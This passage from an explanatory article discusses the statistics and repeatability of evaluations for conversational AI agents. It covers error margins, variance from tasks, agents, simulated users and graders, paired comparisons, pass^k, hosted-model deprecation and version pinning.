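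Relying on hosted models also makes the test harder to repeat. A single preview version of Gemini 3 Flash plays the user and judges each step, so a change to it could alter both the user's replies and the grades. GPT-5.4 also failed on 37 questions because of usage-policy filters, which could change even if the model stays the same.

### The margin of error

Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of 50 tasks, with one attempt at each. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula for the uncertainty:

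95% margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/50) ≈ 0.136

Here p is the success rate and n is the number of tasks. The margin is about 14 points either way, so the agent's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks, and reducing it to 5 points takes about 370 tasks. The margin for DiscoBench's best score is nearly 7 points, so the order of its top three models is uncertain.

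The formula treats the 50 tasks as a random sample of all the tasks the developer cares about. The uncertainty has two parts, which Miller separates as

variance of the average = (T + R/K)/n

T is how much the chance of success varies from task to task, R is how much the result varies between attempts at the same task, and K is the number of attempts per task. In his example, the tasks' chances of success are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, which makes T 1/12 and R 1/6. For 50 tasks, this gives the following margins:

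| Attempts per task | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13.9 points |
| 2 | 11.3 points |
| 4 | 9.8 points |
| Unlimited | 8.0 points |

Extra attempts soon bring little benefit, because they add no new tasks. Treating five attempts at 50 tasks as 250 separate tasks gives a margin of 6.2 points in this example, when the correct figure is 9.5. Counting versions of one task, such as AM-Bench's seven, as separate tasks can also make the margin too small. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct margin was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical reports understate uncertainty by 40% to 60%.

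If the developer only wants to know whether a second run of the same 50 tasks will give the same score, T doesn't matter but R does. In a conversation, R includes the agent, the user and the grader.

### Tasks, agents, users and graders

Repeated runs, paired comparisons and the use of several simulated users reduce different kinds of variation. In a paired comparison, two agents attempt the same tasks, and the developer looks at the difference in their results on each task.

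| Source of variation | Repeated runs | Paired comparison | Several user models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | No help | Helps if the same tasks are hard for both agents | No help |
| Randomness in the agent | Helps | No help | Helps only by adding runs |
| Randomness in the user's replies | Helps | No help | Helps only by adding runs |
| Choice of user model | No help | Removes any effect that is equal for both agents | Helps |
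| Randomness in the grader | Helps | No help | Helps only by adding runs |
| Consistent errors by the grader | No help | Removes any effect that is equal for both agents | No help |

An agent's own randomness changes its score even when the test has no user. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran six agent configurations ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. A configuration's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between runs, and the standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero. With 50 tasks instead of 500, the same randomness would give a standard deviation of about 5 points.

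Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores. Suppose a model answers one true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. At temperature zero, it always gets the first right and the second wrong. The randomness between attempts disappears, but the variance between questions grows. It triples if the model's chances of answering correctly were originally spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The developer is also no longer testing the model as people use it.

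Pairing makes a large difference when two agents are close. If two agents each succeed about 60% of the time on different sets of 50 tasks, the margin for the difference between them is about 19 points. On the same 50 tasks, it falls to about 14, by a rule of thumb from Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, a study of more than 100,000 pairs of models. Wang also shows how pairing and repetition combine on HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems:

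| Method | Smallest difference that is statistically significant |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 2 to 4 points |

A developer comparing two agents in conversation can use the same tasks, private instructions and user model for both, but cannot keep the user's exact words the same. Once the agents write different messages, the user model will reply differently, even with the same random seed. Conversational tests may therefore need more repetition than tests without a user to reach the same precision.

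Even ten thousand runs with one simulated user would still reflect that user's habits, so the choice of user model needs separate treatment. Across Jain and Sandhu's seven simulated users, the agent's average score had a standard deviation of about 5 points, some of it due to chance. Averaging over four such users would roughly halve that deviation. On the 50 airline tasks alone, the same agent scored from 64% to 92%, depending on the simulated user.

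A developer can measure the grader's randomness without generating new conversations by grading the same saved ones again. Regrading won't reveal consistent errors, such as those caused by a wrong reference solution.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) adds two more sources of variation, the harness and outside services. For example, a slow connection can cause a timeout, making the agent fail a task it would normally complete.

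### Two kinds of inconsistency in pass^k

When the simulated user varies between attempts, pass^k can fall because the agent treats the same message differently or because the user behaves differently. Suppose that in one attempt in ten, chosen at random, the simulated traveller just repeats "Portland" when the agent asks which Portland they mean. Agent A fails in all of those attempts and succeeds in all the others. Agent B fails at random in one attempt in ten, whatever the traveller says. Both agents succeed 90% of the time, so both have a pass^5 of 0.9⁵, or 59%.

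To tell them apart, the developer can keep the user's behaviour the same for all five attempts and then average over the different kinds of user. If p is the agent's chance of success with one kind of user, the two measures are

same kind of user each time: average of p⁵

new user each time: (average of p)⁵

Agent A scores 90% on the first and 59% on the second, while Agent B scores 59% on both. Agent A's developer should work on vague answers, and Agent B's should make the agent more consistent. An airline might still prefer the mixed figure because its customers vary too, but that figure is a good forecast only if the simulated users vary about as much as the customers do.

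### Models that change or disappear

Many of these tests depend on models that companies host and regularly retire. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027. GPT-4o mini was the simulated user in the 2025 experiment that split requests into pieces, GPT-4o was the agent throughout Seshadri and colleagues' work, and GPT-4.1 mini was one of Jain and Sandhu's seven simulated users. After the shutdown, other researchers will need substitutes to repeat those experiments, unless they arrange special access. *Deprecation notice*, a copy of an OpenAI email on the company's forum, listed GPT-4 Turbo, one of the 13 models in the airline audit, for shutdown on 23 October 2026.

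OpenAI says it gives at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models, although it announced the January shutdowns only three months ahead. Its preview models may get as little as two weeks. Google also gives at least two weeks' notice for previews, according to a reply in *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle*, a thread on its developer forum about the model DiscoBench relies on. The reply did not include a shutdown date for that model.

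Silently replacing a model is worse than shutting it down, because the test still runs. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements, reports that a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, has answered requests sent to Gemini 2.5 Pro since 1 December 2026. Anyone who reran AskBench today under the name Gemini 2.5 Pro would get a score for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Version pinning means recording and reusing exact versions of everything in the test. Jain and Sandhu report the release of tau2-bench they used, the exact state of its code, their two changes to it, and each model's settings. The settings need to be recorded because readers can't infer them from a model's name. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the user without extended thinking because the software failed to pass that setting on.

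Pinning a hosted model's version can't keep the model available. A developer can avoid this problem by simulating the user with a model whose weights can be downloaded, and keeping a copy. In Jain and Sandhu's test, the open model Gemma 4 31B followed its instructions almost as well as the best hosted model, for less than a third of the cost.

When replacing the user model, it helps to run the same agents with both the old and new models before the old one becomes unavailable. If every agent gains about 5 points, the developer can allow for that when comparing scores from before and after the change. If some agents gain much more than others, the old and new rankings aren't comparable.

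### Corrected tasks and published records

Correcting a faulty task makes a test more accurate but breaks the comparison with earlier scores. If the reference solution was wrong, as in some of the airline tasks, the developer can restore the comparison by regrading the saved results. If the user's instructions were ambiguous, the developer has to run new conversations, because a user with clearer instructions would have said something different.

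Published records let outsiders make this kind of repair too. Kirgis and colleagues argue that companies should release records with every major set of results, including the agent's full instructions and the grader's reasons. Companies may object that this would expose trade secrets or private data, or let future models train on the answers. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators restricted access. With records, other people can check a result without repeating the test, which is especially useful once a model is no longer available.

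### Whether realism and repeatability conflict

Arguably, no test can be both realistic and repeatable. A realistic user reacts to what the agent does, and may misunderstand it or change their mind, so the conversation varies more between agents and from day to day. A developer can prevent this by limiting what the user may say, but the limits remove the behaviour that made the conversation realistic. On this view, every method from fixed scripts to live use gives up some realism for repeatability, or the reverse.

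The argument is convincing for identical messages but weaker for averages and rankings. People never repeat a conversation word for word, but large groups can behave much alike. For example, the three groups of people that Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared resembled one another far more than any simulated user resembled them.

The same researchers also suggest dividing the work between a controlled test and a smaller study with people. The controlled test uses a pinned user and can run after every change to the agent. Wang, He and colleagues propose a similar method for agents that act on people's behalf, in which real people help set the goals and check the simulated users but don't have to take part in every run.

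The size of the human study limits how small a difference it can confirm. Testing two agents on the same 50 tasks takes 100 conversations, which would cost $500 to $700 at SimulatorArena's prices. The margin of error on the difference between the agents would be about 14 points, enough to confirm a 20-point lead but not a 5-point one. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 740 conversations and cost roughly $3,700 to $5,200, which is affordable for a major release but not for every software change.

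A human study also goes out of date, because it shows only that a simulated user was a good enough substitute for people with the agents available at the time. If a new agent asks for five details in one message, people may answer two and ignore the rest, while the simulated user answers all five. The developer would then need to repeat the human study, even though the controlled test hasn't changed.
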